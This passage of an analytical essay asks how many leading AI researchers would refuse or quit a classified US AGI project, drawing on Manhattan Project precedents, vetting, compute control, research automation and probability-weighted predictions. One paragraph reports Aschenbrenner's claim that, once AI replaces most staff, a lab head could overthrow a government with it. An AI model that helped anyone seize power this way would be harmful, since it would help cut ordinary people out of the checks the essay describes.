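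Researchers might also be on the project's payroll before anyone asked them to join. The best-known physicists who refused to join the atomic bomb project did not work for the organization that wanted them, so they could say no and carry on as before. If Aschenbrenner's merger took place, a researcher could refuse only by quitting, which is harder than declining an offer, probably much harder. Hundreds of Google employees signed letters against military work in 2026, but only a handful are known to have resigned over it.

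**Outside jobs.** Most of the physicists who turned down the hydrogen bomb had university posts to stay in. AI engineers can currently join startups as well. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner do that than live in rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris agree that some would refuse to move to a remote, closely watched site, but suspect that many of the best would go because they consider the work a calling and would hate to miss it. Their impression comes from interviews, not a survey, and people may overestimate how much surveillance they could stand. Edward Condon, for example, left Los Alamos after a month. If location turned out to be the main objection, the government could take the work to the researchers, as John Wheeler did with Project Matterhorn in 1951.

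**Foreign-born staff.** The Manhattan Project needed refugees from Europe, and an AGI project would depend even more on people from abroad. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, judging by where they took their first degrees. Standard background checks can take months or years, and many of these researchers might never pass. Harris and Harris worry that China's government can pressure researchers through their relatives. They want vetting to cover family ties, which would affect some American citizens too. They would also let the private labs dismiss people who failed the vetting.

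The pressure for strict vetting is growing. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that in October 2026 the FBI charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say a foreign state was behind it.

The project could therefore lose more people to exclusion than to refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that it wants 300 researchers, 120 of them foreign citizens, and loses 40 because a third of the foreign citizens fail their checks or give up waiting. About 13% of the original 300 would have to refuse for the project to lose as many that way. Officials could reduce the loss by making exceptions, as Groves did for Rotblat, and Harris and Harris suggest expanding a program that helps the national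 laboratories hire foreigners. Slow clearances would also make refusals harder to count, because a researcher who disliked the project could withdraw the application and blame the delay.

**Control of computing power.** A physicist who stayed out of the bomb laboratories could still do nuclear physics, but an AI researcher who stayed out of an AGI project might have no chips to work with. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act appears to let the president control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government's project took enough of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if no law forbade it. Whether officials could use the act this way without Congress or the courts is in dispute. The Pentagon has already raised the act in its 2026 quarrel with Anthropic, according to a Fortune report that SoylentNews summarizes.

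Pyotr Kapitsa's case is the closest parallel. After the Soviet government kept him from returning to Cambridge, he could not do research until it had given him a laboratory and his old equipment. The Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts, so the president could use it to take a researcher's chips but not to make the researcher work.

### Ways out

Moving to another lab is currently the easiest option for a researcher who quits. Josh Engels had offers from two of DeepMind's rivals when he left, and Bloch moved from Los Alamos to a radar laboratory. A merger of the leading labs or a government monopoly on computing power would remove this option. Smaller companies could still hire the researcher, but not to work on the most capable systems.

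Universities took back Bethe and protected Franco Rasetti, and the security chief René Mayrhofer already had a university post when he left Google. A government could discourage universities from hiring refusers by threatening their research grants. During the dispute over missile defense, a Pentagon official hinted that outspoken critics might lose theirs. But a shortage of computing power is more likely to hold back refusers at universities. Qian Xuesen could still teach at Caltech after he lost his clearance, but most rocket research was closed to him. An expert on training very large models might be in a similar position at a university that could not afford to train one.

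Safety institutes offer related work with a protective purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik made a similar move from a Soviet weapons institute to a British public health laboratory, but he had to defect to do it. An institute can evaluate only the models it has access to, so if the project did not share its models, outside researchers would be left testing older or weaker ones. The project could also hire the institutes as contractors, so a researcher who went to one might still end up working for the project.

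Governments have tried hardest to stop scientists from leaving for foreign employers. The Soviet Union refused to let Kapitsa leave, the United States barred Qian from leaving for five years, and the State Department took away Condon's passport in 1945. Officials would have the same motive to stop AI researchers from leaving. According to Harris and Harris, experts can pass on trade secrets worth billions of dollars and months of experiments in a ten-minute conversation, so a researcher would not need to carry documents.

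An alliance could also close off friendly countries to refusers. Situational Awareness proposes bringing Britain, Japan and South Korea into the project. An American who moved to a lab in London might then find that it was part of the same effort, as the British bomb project became part of the Manhattan Project. The remaining foreign jobs would be in neutral or rival countries, and a refuser who took one in China would look like a defector, whatever the reason for going.

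The government would find it difficult to stop researchers from moving to another field, as Rasetti did when he took up fossils and Rotblat did when he took up medical physics. It would have to conscript researchers or assign civilians to particular jobs, and Congress declined to allow civilian job assignments even in 1944. Many researchers would still find it painful to leave their field, especially if they think they are doing the most important work in history.

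Whether scientists can campaign publicly against a project depends most on whether its existence is secret. Bethe could campaign against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 because Truman had announced it, but a former insider in a secret project would have to keep quiet. Someone who declined when first approached, before learning any secrets, would probably be freer to speak but would know less about the project.

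Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for those who stay, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel reviews technical objections. A representative would argue the case so that the objector could remain anonymous. She warns that nobody has yet tested whether American whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. Such a panel could judge a claim that a model was unsafe, but it could do little for a researcher who thought the model worked perfectly and that the government should not have it.

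### Automated research

All the earlier programs needed people to do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that trend continues, a scientist's refusal to work on AI might matter much less in a few years.

The 26% figure needs some caution because Anthropic rated its own research, using its own models. It measures the share of work that Claude leads, with people still supervising, so it does not mean that Claude produces 26% of the results or that the company could manage with 26% fewer researchers.

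The earlier staffing example shows what automation could do to a delay. In a program of 100 equally productive people, ten refusals that took six months to replace cost 0.6 months. Now suppose that AI systems do half of the work and people do the other half, and that the two outputs simply add up. The missing tenth of the staff then accounts for only 5% of total output. Over six months the program loses 0.3 months of work, or about nine days. In general, the delay is

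delay = *r* × (1 − *a*) × *T*

where *r* is the share of researchers who refuse, *a* is the share of output that comes from AI, and *T* is the time it takes to replace the refusers. Automation might reduce *T* as well, since a new researcher with good AI assistants could become useful sooner. If *T* fell from six months to one, the delay would be about a day and a half.

The outputs may not simply add up, however. If AI systems can do only as much as people have time to direct and check, losing a tenth of the people reduces total output by a tenth, and the delay is again 0.6 months, however much of the work the AI does. If the refusers are the only people who can judge whether a new method is working, the program could still wait up to six months for their replacements. So automation would reduce the leverage of ordinary researchers first. The few who decide what the AI systems should work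 on might become harder to replace until the systems could do that too.

Timing would therefore matter more than it did for the bomb. A researcher who refuses before automation takes over withholds labor the project needs, but one who quits afterward leaves behind models that can continue the work, including models he helped train. Aschenbrenner warns in Situational Awareness that the head of a private lab might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He uses this to argue for government control, but a government in charge of the same systems would not need the staff's cooperation either. There would also be fewer people inside who could warn anyone.

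### Mass refusal or rallying round

Some conditions favor a much larger refusal than any in the history of secret weapons. Harris and Harris say, based on conversations with 12 current or former researchers at frontier labs, that typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI run from 10% to 80%. A researcher who believes these estimates has reason to fear that AGI would endanger the side that built it, whereas a physicist could believe that a working hydrogen bomb would protect his own side. The core group of researchers is also small and close-knit, so a pledge could spread through it quickly, as the boycott of missile defense research spread through the leading physics departments in about a year.

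But many of those physicists were renouncing money they did not want, whereas AI researchers would be giving up their own jobs. Few who fear AI have done that so far, and many are still helping to build it, so their estimates of the danger are a weaker sign of future refusal than they seem.

There is also a good case that researchers would join a project. Situational Awareness already calls joining it "our duty to serve the free world", and Wheeler, Bethe and many others accepted a similar argument when they feared the Soviet Union. A national project might also attract some of the people who now object to the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful American rival would overtake it. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over its race to build superintelligence, might prefer one project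 to several competing labs, unless it replaced their race with one against China.

The Genesis Mission offers some evidence of enthusiasm for government AI work. The Energy Department usually gets a few hundred responses to a large call for research proposals, but it got about 5,000 for the Genesis Mission call and expected to fund perhaps 50 at first (MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026)). The responses show that scientists have no general objection to such work, but because the call was mostly for civilian science, they don't show how many would accept secrecy or build AGI for the military.

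A foreign attack, or convincing evidence that China was about to build AGI, would make scientists much more likely to rally to the project. Mass refusal would require peace, an openly announced purpose, and a pledge that committed its signers to resign. It would also probably have to begin before the project controlled most of the jobs.

### Predictions

Suppose the US government invites about 300 leading AI researchers to join a classified AGI project. The country is at peace, other labs are still hiring, and people still do or direct most of the research. Teller's recruiting drive in early 1950 is the closest precedent, because the physicists he approached also knew what the work was for and had other jobs. The percentages below are judgments of how likely each prediction is to be right, because there are too few cases to calculate them.

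Fewer than one in five of the scientists invited would refuse, or quit in the first year, because they objected to the project itself (80% confidence). Only one scientist is known to have left wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds, and resignations over military AI have been rare. The main evidence for a higher share comes from 1950, when several of the most sought-after theorists declined, though their reasons are mostly unknown. Others would refuse because of the secrecy or the location, and they could easily outnumber the objectors. The chance that more than half would refuse on principle is about 5%. The one-in-five prediction would be wrong if a fifth of the research staff at a leading lab pledged to resign and then did. In a war, the share of objectors would probably be below one in twenty (75% confidence), and large-scale resignations during the fighting would show that estimate to be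 wrong.

Most of the objectors would refuse or quit within a few weeks of being invited or learning the terms (65%). Lise Meitner and Rasetti refused when recruiters approached them, and Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI soon after its Pentagon agreement became public. A smaller group might leave later if they learned that the rival program had failed, as Rotblat did. The largest group might leave once the emergency was over, as happened at Los Alamos after the war. The prediction would be wrong if more people left over the project's aims after a year inside than at the start.

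Most refusers would probably (70%) have another post, a firm job offer or enough savings to live on. This fits Max Born, Isidor Rabi, Bethe and Mayrhofer, but Meitner refused from a poor position, and historians are less likely to have heard of obscure refusers. A wave of resignations by junior staff with nowhere to go would count strongly against this prediction. The authorities would also probably (65%) exclude more researchers than refused on principle. Einstein and Qian are the obvious precedents, though neither shows how common exclusion would be. Quick clearances for most of the foreign staff would prove this second prediction wrong.

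Fewer than one in twenty refusers would go to work for a rival state (85%). Most would stay in AI or a neighboring field, usually in the same country. Few Soviet weapons biologists are known to have gone to Iran even after their program collapsed, and Condon and Bloch moved to other American laboratories. The prediction is much less certain for researchers the government shut out. Qian went to China after losing his clearance, and Chinese researchers who lost their jobs in a purge of the labs might return to China in large numbers. If refusers who could still work in the United States also left for China, the prediction would be wrong for them too.

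Refusals alone would delay the project by less than three months (75%). Neither the refusals of 1950 nor the boycott of missile defense is known to have caused a delay. Iraq's nuclear program suffered more when it lost two important scientists, but it had far fewer people to replace them. This prediction would be wrong if officials or participants traced a delay of six months or more to the absence of particular researchers. Such evidence might take decades to emerge, because the people who knew would be sworn to secrecy.

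If the refusers could speak publicly, they would probably affect the project more by influencing Congress than by withholding their work (60%). David Parnas's essays on missile defense are only weak evidence for this, since Congress had other reasons to cut that program. The prediction would be wrong if an openly announced AGI project lost well-known researchers, stalled for lack of them, and still got all the money it asked for.
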